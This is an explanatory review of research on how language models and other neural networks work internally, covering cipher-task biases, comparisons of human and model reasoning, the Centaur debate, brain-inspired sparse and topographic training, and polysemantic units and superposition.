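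Controls make other explanations less likely. Language models receive text as tokens rather than letters, but both models could spell nearly all of 1,000 test words, so missing information about spelling probably doesn't explain their errors. GPT-4 sorted words correctly into alphabetical order in 80% of trials and into reverse alphabetical order in 32%. Web pages mention the reverse order about 150 times less often. With numbers, where web pages mention both orders about equally often, it scored 82% for ascending and 80% for descending, so the gap for words probably doesn't arise because reversing an order is harder.

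GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 was by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues counted. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have differed from their sample. They claim only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that models can't do the harder ones.

### The same ciphers on later models

The effect persists in a preview version of OpenAI's o1, a model trained specifically to reason, which works through a problem in a hidden chain of reasoning before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, found that its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely.

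The difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, but it came back when the tasks were harder, for instance when o1 had to sort words that all begin with *i*. It also showed in the length of the hidden reasoning. When o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words, it was right 100% of the time, and with second letters 99.9%, but the second letters took far more tokens. Psychologists use reaction times in the same way, to find differences in difficulty that accuracy doesn't show.

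Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4o some texts made of real words and others made of nonsense words. The table shows how often GPT-4o got the whole text right in December 2024 when they only stated the shift and asked for the answer.

| Task | Text | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | real words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding | nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
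| Encoding | real words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding | nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

The common shift helped only with real words. If GPT-4o had been better at moving letters three places in general, it should have done better on the nonsense too. Musawi and Lu suspect that it had memorised how some words look in Caesar's cipher. Each figure comes from only 25 texts, so the differences within the nonsense rows mean little.

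They also asked GPT-4o to write out which letter stands for which before answering. Its tables were almost always correct, but with real words and a shift of six, it then gave the right text only 10% of the time. So a model that states a rule correctly doesn't necessarily follow it, and a wrong answer doesn't show that the model has no access to the rule.

The evidence for GPT-5.1, a newer model, is less direct. *Rashid* (2026) describes a test in which it had to decipher and translate coded text in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French. GPT-5.1 consistently guessed that the original language was English. When the script wasn't Latin, it claimed that someone had mapped English words or letters onto it. This looks like a preference for the most likely kind of text, but the test can't measure the effect because GPT-5.1 had to work out the cipher itself and nobody varied how likely the answers were.

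To retest this properly on the models of 2026, researchers would need longer or stranger messages, because a model that solves every cipher, or that can write and run a decoding program, makes no errors to compare. With such a model, they would have to count the tokens it uses instead.

### Everyday reasoning in people and models

The models' failures look unlike human ones, because a person who can shift letters by three can presumably also shift them by two. People are less consistent in everyday reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenes with a gap and two ways to fill it. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either "warmer" or "colder". Other versions state the outcome and put the gap in the cause.

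People chose the intended answer 71% of the time. The model most like them, gemma-4-12b, chose it 61% of the time and did poorly on the same types of question. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, the model's preference for the intended answer had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. The match was weaker within a topic.

Irrelevant details strongly affected people's answers. When the item on the table was coffee, 79% of people said it would get colder, compared with fewer than 1% when it was stew. Someone reasoning from an abstract model of how heat works would treat the two alike, so Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people, like language models, often match the whole situation to familiar patterns.

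Readers may instead assume that a stove mentioned in a story matters, and since people heat stew on stoves, "warmer" would be a sensible guess about an odd story. Studdiford and Lupyan asked 70 more people the same questions twice and found that the odds of a wrong answer the second time were about 3.8 times as high after a wrong answer the first time. This is evidence against inattention, but it doesn't rule out the stove explanation, because a reader who made that assumption once would make it again.

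Studdiford and Lupyan's explanation of a second finding is also doubtful. People did better with questions like "Milwaukee is north of Ali" (64%) than with questions like "The painting is north of Ali" (58%). They suggest that a city makes people imagine an outdoor scene, where compass directions come naturally. But people also did better with distant places than with objects like the painting (75% against 67%) when the questions used "in front of" and "behind", where imagining an indoor scene should have helped.

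To find out what makes a model answer like a person, researchers made two changed versions of each question. In one, they changed the relation that decides the answer, such as north to south. In the other, they changed a detail that shouldn't matter, such as painting to mountain. They then used activation patching, replacing the activations of one attention head at a time with those from a changed question. They classed a head as abstraction-sensitive if patching it affected the answer mainly with the first kind of change, and as content-sensitive if it did so mainly with the second.

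Content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive attention heads both existed, and the activity of both helped to predict human accuracy, though the content-sensitive heads helped more. Removing the most content-sensitive heads quickly made gemma-4-12b's answers less like people's, while removing the most abstraction-sensitive heads did less harm than removing random ones. The same held on average across 15 models, and again with new scenes that differed only in an irrelevant object.

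This goes further than comparing answers, but the usual caution about lesions applies. The content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, whereas the random ones came from the whole model. Removing the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did. Some of these heads may carry forward which object the scene is about. Any system needs that information, even one with an excellent model of how heat works, and losing it would make a model both less accurate and less like a person. Removing random heads from the same layers would be a better comparison.

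The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, and matched people's answers less closely because they avoided common mistakes. The experiment did not intervene on people's brains, so the claim that people reason by pattern matching rests on the similarity between their answers and a model's. Critics of Centaur object to the same kind of inference.

### Centaur and its critics

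In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B further trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. They proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) describe Centaur's results in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* and dispute what they mean.

Much of the dispute concerns one game. The player chooses between two rockets, which favour different planets. Each flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. On the planet, the player chooses between two aliens, who may hand over treasure, with odds that slowly change. Suppose a rocket flies to its less usual planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who simply repeats rewarded choices will take the same rocket again, while one who plans will take the other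 rocket, because it flies to that planet more often.

People differ in how much they plan, and Centaur reproduced this spread when it played by itself. It also predicted people's choices in a version that was not in its training data, with magic carpets instead of rockets. Such predictions are usually scored by the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose. Lower is better, and tossing a coin scores 0.69. The table converts each score back into a typical probability.

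| System | Score | Typical probability of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, given task information | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1, given task information | 0.55 | 58% |
| Earlier cognitive model of the task | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without Centaur's training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, without the current trial's reward | 0.67 | 51% |
| GPT-5.1, without the current trial's reward | 0.69 | 50% |

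The rows with task information come from Da Pelo and colleagues. They let ordinary language models look up the game's reward scheme in a file, and the models got close to Centaur's score without training on human decisions. They argue that Centaur's success therefore needs no human-like process. Assuming that it does commits what they call the ascription fallacy, which is explaining a machine by a theory of human behaviour because its output matches human output.

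The last two rows weaken Da Pelo and colleagues' experiment. When they removed the current trial's reward from the file, the models' scores fell almost to the level of a coin toss. A human player learns the reward only after choosing, so the good scores seem to depend on information that the players didn't have. The comparison with Centaur is also rough because they estimated probabilities from 150 repeated answers per decision, while Centaur's score uses the model's own probabilities. They acknowledge the sensitivity to task information and the difference in method.

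Their conceptual argument doesn't depend on the experiment. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to match human choices, so the training should produce a good match whatever goes on inside the model. Da Pelo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to response times. People take longer when they are less certain, and Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variance in their response times. But that uncertainty is calculated from Centaur's choice probabilities, so any model that had learned the same probabilities would do as well, however long its own calculations took. The token counts of o1 are better evidence about difficulty, because they measure work the model did.

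Binz and colleagues also reported that the extra training made Centaur's activations better at predicting brain scans. In reply, Da Pelo and colleagues showed language models an example of activity in 14 brain regions and had them write down predicted activity for each decision. They report that these predictions could correlate highly with real scans. The example already gave a typical profile across regions, so a high correlation of that kind is easy to obtain, but this doesn't show that Centaur's result arose in the same way.

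They then rate how far Centaur's workings satisfy four requirements taken from research on human learning:

- It updates its estimates after each piece of feedback.
- It plans by combining the rockets' odds with the value of each planet.
- It retains information during a trial.
- Its memory is limited, as human working memory is.

Centaur satisfies only the third requirement, which carries a sixth of the weight, so its structural score is 0.17, compared with 0.96 for matching human performance. The rating for planning is open to question. Da Pelo and colleagues give Centaur no credit because its architecture has no explicit table of the rockets' odds. But researchers have used interchange intervention to find algorithms in networks that had no explicit tables built in either. Finding out whether Centaur represents and uses the odds requires examining its activations, because its architecture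 can't settle the question either way. The updating requirement has a similar problem, since a language model can adapt to feedback in its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

### Testing for human processes

Reading human traits into a model may lead researchers to look for the wrong mechanism, according to He and colleagues. Results from one model may also fail to hold for another.

Tests taken only from human psychology make this mistake more likely, because they tend to reveal what models and people have in common. Few psychologists would have thought to check whether someone who can shift letters by three can also shift them by two. McCoy and colleagues found this failure in language models because they started from what the models learn to do.

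The reply to the warning is that a human process attributed to a network is a hypothesis, which controlled experiments can test. Psychologists have to test such hypotheses even when they study people. Neuroscientists once believed that people adapt their movements to new conditions mainly by correcting an internal model after each error, but more precise behavioural experiments showed that repetition and reward probably contribute through separate mechanisms.

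Researchers could test Centaur by announcing halfway through the game that the two rockets have swapped destinations. A player who plans should switch rockets on the next trial, before any new reward arrives, whereas a player who repeats rewarded choices has no reason to. If Centaur predicted that the planners would switch immediately and the others would not, it would have captured more than the typical pattern of choices. Researchers could then look for activations that encode the rockets' odds, replace them with activations from a game with the opposite odds, and see whether the predicted choice also changes.

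## Networks built to have biological features

Engineers built most of the networks described so far to perform well, and researchers then had to work out how they do it. Researchers can also train a network to be easier to interpret. Some try to do this by copying a property of the brain, such as short connections, neighbouring cells that respond alike, sparse activity, or learning rules that use only local information. If the resulting network is easier to understand, that might be because it's more like a brain, or just because it has fewer parts to keep track of.

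### A cost on long connections

A long nerve fibre takes up space, uses energy and delays the signal, so it pays for brains to keep connections short. In an ordinary artificial network, distance means nothing. You can swap two units in a layer, along with their connections, and neither the network's output nor the usual training penalties change. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, suggest that this is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives each unit a position in space and charges for every connection by its length. Training then minimises

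prediction error + λ Σ *d* |*w*|

where *w* is a connection's weight, *d* is its length and λ sets how much the cost matters. (Biases carry a similar charge.) The length is

*d* = *A* |*x* − *x*′| + *y*

where *x* and *x*′ are the horizontal positions of the two units and *y* is the gap between layers. With *A* = 2 and *y* = 0.5, a weight of 0.3 costs 0.15 if one unit is directly above the other, and 0.39 if they are 0.4 apart. If *A* is zero, both connections cost 0.15. The method then becomes L1 regularisation, a standard way to make networks sparse that has nothing to do with distance. Every 200 training steps, the program also swaps units within a layer if this shortens the connections.

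Liu and colleagues mostly judged the results by looking at drawings of the trained networks. One network learned to compute *x*₂² + sin(π*x*₄) and (*x*₁ + *x*₃)³ from the same four inputs, and its connections separated into two parts, one for each formula. In another, which learned the distance formula √((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*x*₃ − *x*₄)²), only one unit in a late layer was active, and its activation closely followed the quantity under the square root. A drawing of an ordinary network would have thousands of lines, so neither pattern would be visible.

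A third network learned to add modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 = 11 because the count returns to zero at 59. It formed three visible modules, and removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but if each module could find the answer alone, the network would still work with two. Each module probably supplies evidence that the others lack, though the drawing doesn't show how they divide the work.

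Performance fell only slightly on most tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits dropped from 98.5% to 98.0%, and three other tasks stayed at 100%. The error on the distance formula rose about elevenfold, but only from 0.00012 to 0.0013. All the networks were tiny. The one transformer had two layers and represented each token with 32 numbers, and every experiment ran on an ordinary processor in two hours or less.

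### Comparing the wiring cost with plain sparsity

The wiring cost makes a network sparse as well as local, so a fair test has to compare the wiring cost with sparsity alone. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small digit-recognition networks in several ways and used activation patching to find two circuits in each. For example, to find a circuit for detecting circles, Nainani copied activations from a run on an 8 into a run on a 3. The 8 also has more ink on its left side, so the circuit may detect that instead. In the table, the mismatch is the difference between the circuit's output and the whole network's, and the size is the share of the network's connections that are in the circuit.

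| Training | Circles: mismatch | Circles: size | Straight lines: mismatch | Straight lines: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 13.7% | 7.12 | 13.7% |
| L1 only | 2.34 | 4.5% | 1.38 | 4.4% |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 | 3.7% | 1.69 | 4.2% |
| L1 with wiring cost and swaps | 1.27 | 1.4% | 1.33 | 1.6% |

Plain L1 regularisation accounts for 86% of the improvement in mismatch for circles and 99% for straight lines. The remaining difference may be partly chance, because Nainani trained only one network of each kind. Swapping units doesn't change what a network computes or how large its weights are, so "L1 only" and "L1 with swaps" should give nearly the same results. They differ by 0.4 for circles and 0.3 for lines, which suggests that results vary by about this much between training runs.

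The wiring cost produced circuits about a third the size of those from L1 alone. But the whole network was also sparser, and a stronger L1 penalty might have shrunk the circuits as much. The penalties barely sped up the automatic search for circuits, which took 94 seconds for circles with either penalty and 95 with none.

The swaps also show that part of the benefit comes from how the network is drawn. Someone could train a network with L1 regularisation and then rearrange its units to shorten the lines between them. This wouldn't change the network, but it might well make the modules visible.

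### Units laid out on a sheet

In much of the visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to similar things. The first visual area contains "pinwheels", points around which the cells' preferred edge angle changes smoothly, and higher areas contain patches that respond to faces. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) describes image networks that develop similar patterns when designers place the units on a sheet and train neighbours to respond alike. Some of these networks lost accuracy as a result.

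TopoLM is a language model built on the same principle, with 12 blocks and about the size of the smallest GPT-2. In each layer, 784 units occupy a grid of 28 by 28. For each layer the training adds a spatial loss,

*SL* = ½ (1 − corr(*r*, *d*))

where *r* lists how strongly the activations of each pair of units correlate, and *d* lists one divided by the distance between them. Take three units in a row. The inverse distances are 1 and 1 for the neighbouring pairs and 0.5 for the pair at the ends. If the activations correlate at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, the two lists agree perfectly and the loss is 0. If the correlations are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, the loss is 1. The total training loss is the usual loss for predicting the next word plus 2.5 times the spatial losses. To save computation, the program measures each spatial loss on five small neighbourhoods chosen at random.

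After training, TopoLM's layers had patches of units that preferred verbs and patches that preferred nouns. Rathi and colleagues measured this clustering with Moran's *I*, which is close to 0 for a random arrangement and close to 1 if neighbours have very similar preferences. TopoLM scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for a model trained without the spatial loss and 0.96 for human brain scans. A scanner blurs the activity of nearby cells together. When Rathi and colleagues blurred the models' activations in the same way, TopoLM's score rose to 0.81 and the other model's to 0.60, so blurring alone can make an unstructured model look fairly organised.

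TopoLM was trained without brain data, but its clusters were much stronger for concrete words than for abstract ones (0.80 against 0.23), which fits an earlier finding in people. Unlike the brain's language areas, though, TopoLM's language units did not respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words.

The spatial loss made next-word prediction slightly worse (a loss of 3.08 instead of 2.97). TopoLM scored 71% on a test of grammar, compared with 76% for the ordinary model, but did slightly better on a set of other language tasks (68% against 65%).

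*Topoformer* (2025) imposes a layout differently, by restricting some connections inside a transformer to nearby units, and scales this up to a BERT-type model. It also argues that spatial organisation aids interpretability, calling the brain "more naïvely interpretable" than modern networks for this reason.

That is true for someone with a brain scanner. Each point in a scan averages the activity of many cells. If verb cells and noun cells were thoroughly mixed, every point would respond about equally to verbs and nouns, and the scan would not reveal the two groups. Neuroscientists can find a face area because the cells that respond to faces are close together. Someone studying an artificial network can record every unit separately, so they don't need the units to be close together.

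To draw their maps, Rathi and colleagues had to test each unit's response to verbs and nouns. The same test would find the verb units of an ordinary model wherever they were, and a program could then place units with similar responses next to each other. The layout is more useful for explaining why the brain's language areas are organised as they are, which was Rathi and colleagues' aim.

Training neighbouring units to respond alike changes the activations themselves, so a layout might also help interpretability by gathering a function into one patch that researchers could remove or steer as a whole. Researchers could test this by removing a patch of verb units from TopoLM and the same number of the most verb-selective units from the ordinary model, then comparing how specifically each removal affects verbs.

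### Sparse connections and sparse activity

In the largest of these experiments, at OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code with nearly all weights fixed at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each table of weights and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty to shrink them. It gradually lowers the number it keeps, until about one weight in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. The models' activity is also mildly sparse, with about a quarter of the activations nonzero.

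Brains are sparse too, but Gao and colleagues made their models sparse to reduce superposition. In an ordinary network, a unit connects to thousands of others, so the network can easily spread a concept over many units. In these models a unit has only a few dozen connections, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), and spreading a concept out would use them up.

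Gao and colleagues measured the effect by writing 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Near the start of the model, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the text. The whole algorithm needs only nine connections. The parts involved have 41 connections in all, so someone might be able to find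 the circuit without knowing the task.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough for two. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. They could also cause errors by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so studying the sparse model seems to have revealed something about them too.

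These three circuits are the best cases, since Gao and colleagues chose ones that looked simple. Each took about a day of work. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and some parts that the explanation leaves out have another 1,217. The circuit would therefore be hard to find without knowing the task.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models to ever match the efficiency of ordinary ones. Instead, they propose training a sparse model together with an ordinary one and learning "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In a first test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and carried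 the change across a bridge. The ordinary model then became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark after a double one. A similar test with a different signal had a weaker effect.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit is useful only if the model works that way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and largely confirmed that their circuits are smaller, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third. But the search could find circuits for things the model doesn't do. Drori gave it a nonsensical task, to output "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 components were enough to do this more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for choosing correctly between "he" and "she".

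In another task, the model must continue "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". A circuit could choose the pronoun that matches the gender of the first name, or the one opposite to the gender of the second. Both rules work if the two names always differ in gender, as they did in the examples used to find the circuits. On prompts with two men or two women, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 circuits that passed the original test almost always failed on these prompts.

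One likely reason, which a commenter on Drori's post points out, is that switching off many components gives the search a lot of freedom. It can remove parts whose effects happen to cancel out, and so produce behaviour the intact model doesn't have. The commenter suggests switching off random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the other components instead of all of them.

As Drori says, his results count against the search method, not sparse training. They also don't transfer directly to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set the removed activations to zero, which gave him smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which Drori thinks may be more faithful. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted errors in the complete model, which is better evidence for it than its small size.

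### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task. They set a single weight to zero, collect the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have another language model write a short rule that describes those places. One weight mattered at the words "import" and "from", for example. They then score the rule by

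recovery = (loss without the weight − loss with the weight restored where the rule holds) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404, and restoring it only at "import" and "from" lowers the loss to 2.34004. This recovers 0.00036 of the 0.0004 increase, or 90%. A rule passes if restoring the weight where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the increase, restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count the weight as robustly interpretable only if the rule keeps working on new samples of text.

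By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights were interpretable in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's. The figure was 1.5% for Drori's ordinary model with the same architecture, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary model from 2023. Using a different language model to write the rules changes the percentages but not the order of the four models.

The method can divide a unit's role more finely than its activations do. One unit in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights matter for different kinds of numbers, such as those with one, two or three digits. But the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it does. At least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model also have no robust rule. Some of these weights may respond to meanings that a rule about nearby words can't express.

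An ordinary network may also be easier to understand than its weights suggest. A 2026 article in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability publication, discusses "interference weights", which are large effective connections between components that are never active together on real text. Someone reading these weights could infer a function that doesn't exist. If such weights are common, single weights are poor units of analysis in an ordinary network, and the low figures above are weak evidence about whether the network has understandable parts of another kind. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the ordinary units of language models, outside the attention heads, are as sparse a basis for describing circuits as sparse autoencoder features. Researchers might then find reasonably small circuits without training special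 models.

### Learning from local information

A local learning rule, unlike backpropagation, uses only what is available at the connection itself. The simplest one, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, is

Δ*w* = η*xy*

where *x* and *y* are the activations of the two connected units and η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1 and the activations are 1 and 0.5, the weight grows by 0.05. One might hope to read such a weight as a record of how often the two units were active together.

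This works only while the network has learned very little. In a Hopfield network, which stores memories with a rule of this kind, each unit is either 1 or −1 in each memory. If two units agree in one memory and disagree in another, the weight between them becomes 1 − 1 = 0, which looks as if nothing had been learned, although both memories contributed to it. With hundreds of memories, a single weight reveals almost nothing about any one of them. A local rule therefore doesn't prevent the overlap that makes ordinary networks hard to read. It isn't necessary either, since the modular, topographic and sparse networks above all learned by backpropagation.

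*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), by a team at the company Pathway, presents an architecture as a link between transformers and models of the brain. The team experimented on the architecture's synapses, its counterparts to the connections between nerve cells. Showing that its biological features make it easier to interpret would require comparing it with an equally sparse transformer trained in the usual way.

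### The missing control

Sparsity is the best supported of these features. It helps because a unit with 20 connections is easier to trace than one with 2,000, which would be true however densely the brain's neurons were connected. Drori's two models are a useful comparison because they have the same architecture but differ in sparsity.

Researchers still need to make this kind of comparison for wiring cost and topography. They should compare a network trained with a wiring cost to one that has the same number of nonzero weights, predicts equally well, and has had its units rearranged after training. They should compare a topographic network to an ordinary one whose units a program has sorted by their responses. They should then use each network to predict errors on new inputs, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists, because a clear drawing or a small circuit can be misleading.

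Even together, these features aren't enough to make a system understandable. The brain combines all of them, and neuroscientists still can't explain most of what it does. Part of the trouble is that they have much less access to a brain than researchers have to an artificial network, so a defender of the biological approach could still say that the features help, but only in combination.

Biology can still suggest features worth trying, and the idea of penalizing long connections came from brains. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* recommends copying selected properties of the brain rather than the whole brain, but says it is very hard to predict which properties matter for safety. An added difficulty for interpretability is that brains didn't evolve to be understood. Short connections and sparse activity save space and energy even if nobody can work out what the connections do.

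## Case studies of what units inside trained models do

Someone interpreting a trained network has to choose whether to describe a single unit, a direction across many units, a circuit, or something larger. Neuroscientists faced the same choice, and many of them started with single cells.

### Cells that respond to one concept

In 1972 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that what we perceive corresponds to activity in a fairly small number of high-level neurons, each representing something about as complex as the meaning of a word. This became known as the single-neuron doctrine. If he was right, you could work out what a brain represents by finding the active neurons and looking up what each one responds to.

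In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and co-authors described recordings from electrodes implanted in the brains of epilepsy patients. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name, but not to other names. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* (2021) compares this cell to a unit in CLIP, an image model released that year. The unit responds to a picture of a spider, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book character Spider-Man. OpenAI found most of the units it examined in one version of CLIP easy to interpret.

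A few pictures can show that a cell responds to Halle Berry, but testing more pictures can never rule out that it also responds to something else. In the same line of research, a cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*. One could say that the cell has two meanings, the two actresses, or just one, the series. The Spider-Man unit is ambiguous in the same way, because spiders and superheroes are different things with an obvious connection.

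### Units that respond to several things

Many neurons respond to mixtures of things that have no obvious connection to each other. For example, cells in the prefrontal cortex often respond to combinations of a stimulus and a rule, which is part of the evidence for the population view.

The best-known example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated things, is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts that a 2020 paper described the unit as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. You can't tell from its activation alone whether the picture contains a cat or a car.

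A unit can have several meanings for ordinary reasons. The middle bar of a digital clock lights up for 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 because those numerals share it as a part. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this kind of composition among several ways a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that a unit may also respond to two unrelated meanings because they share a word. A detector for the word "bank" will respond whether the word refers to a lender or a riverside.

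### Three concepts in two units

Superposition is a more worrying explanation, because the things that share a unit then need not have anything in common. Suppose a layer has two units and has to store three concepts. It could give each concept a direction, with the three directions spaced equally around a circle:

- dog = (1, 0)
- cat = (−0.5, 0.87)
- car = (−0.5, −0.87)

A unit in the next layer can read off a concept if its weights are that concept's two numbers and it turns negative sums into zero.

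| Concepts present | Activations | Reading for dog | Reading for cat | Reading for car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| car | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dog and cat | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly for one concept at a time, gives weak readings for two and fails for three. Whether it's worth using depends on how often concepts appear together. If the three concepts occur independently and each is in 1% of pictures, two or more appear together in about 3 pictures in 10,000. That rises to half of all pictures if each concept is in half of them.

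Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on this kind of problem. When the concepts were common, the networks stored only the most important ones. When the concepts were rare, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, often in regular arrangements like this triangle. So superposition does happen in networks where it is useful, but these networks were designed to make it useful, and we can't infer from them how much superposition a large model contains.

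A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. It has a long list of directions *d*ᵢ, called features, and describes each vector of activations *x* as a sum of a few of them, with strengths *f*ᵢ that can't be negative. Training minimises

‖*x* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a language model with one block and 512 ordinary units. They obtained thousands of features, many of them much easier to describe than the units. One feature responded to Arabic script and another to DNA sequences.

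The penalty can also produce features that the network doesn't use. In the example above, a picture with a dog and a cat gives (0.5, 0.87). Describing it as one dog plus one cat incurs a penalty of 2λ, but a fourth feature pointing at (0.5, 0.87) would reduce the penalty to λ. If dogs and cats appear together often enough, training will favour a "dog with cat" feature whether or not the network represents the pair as a single concept. Autoencoders also find describable features in networks with random weights, and the usual summary scores often don't distinguish these from the features of a trained network. *Methodological disaster zone* cites the further result that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering with them.

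### The cat-and-car unit reread

This effort is unnecessary if the units were readable to begin with. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who helped write the 2020 paper, now thinks most of them were. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence for superposition.

Cammarata went back to the pictures that most strongly activate the cat-and-car unit and looked for one thing they had in common. He concluded that it was a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. The unit also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. The Hindustan Times adds that it doesn't respond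 to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata counts more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by different kinds of object. On this reading, the cat-and-car unit detects a single feature for which English has no everyday noun.

A shared feature is easy to find among a dozen pictures after the fact, so the pictures that do not activate the unit are better evidence than the ones that do. A revision of 30 October also says that the unit still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. That leaves open whether a cat's face activates the unit more than an equally sharp V in another object. Drawings that vary the angle of the V and the object separately could test this.

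Researchers had found almost no interpretable units in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames weak tools and the network's design, which made the late layers overflow. He reports that with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's units are easy to interpret.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a unit acquires new meanings that branch off from old ones. One unit in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another, in a frontier model, responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings of web-address code and some Bengali. In an account quoted in Zvi's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata says he expected this one to be an arbitrary mixture at last, but he decoded the strings and found words with "pr".

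The Aniston cell fits this pattern, since its second meaning is related to its first. If concepts instead share a unit only because they rarely occur together, as superposition predicts, retraining the network from different starting weights should group them differently. If they share it because they are related, similar groupings should tend to recur.

### How many units have one meaning

The essay's audits are more important than its reinterpretations of individual units, because a few examples can't show that most units are readable. In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, a project he had started there could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL. He now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer open model, he counts the positive and negative ends of each unit's activity separately, as two "poles". He estimates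 that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

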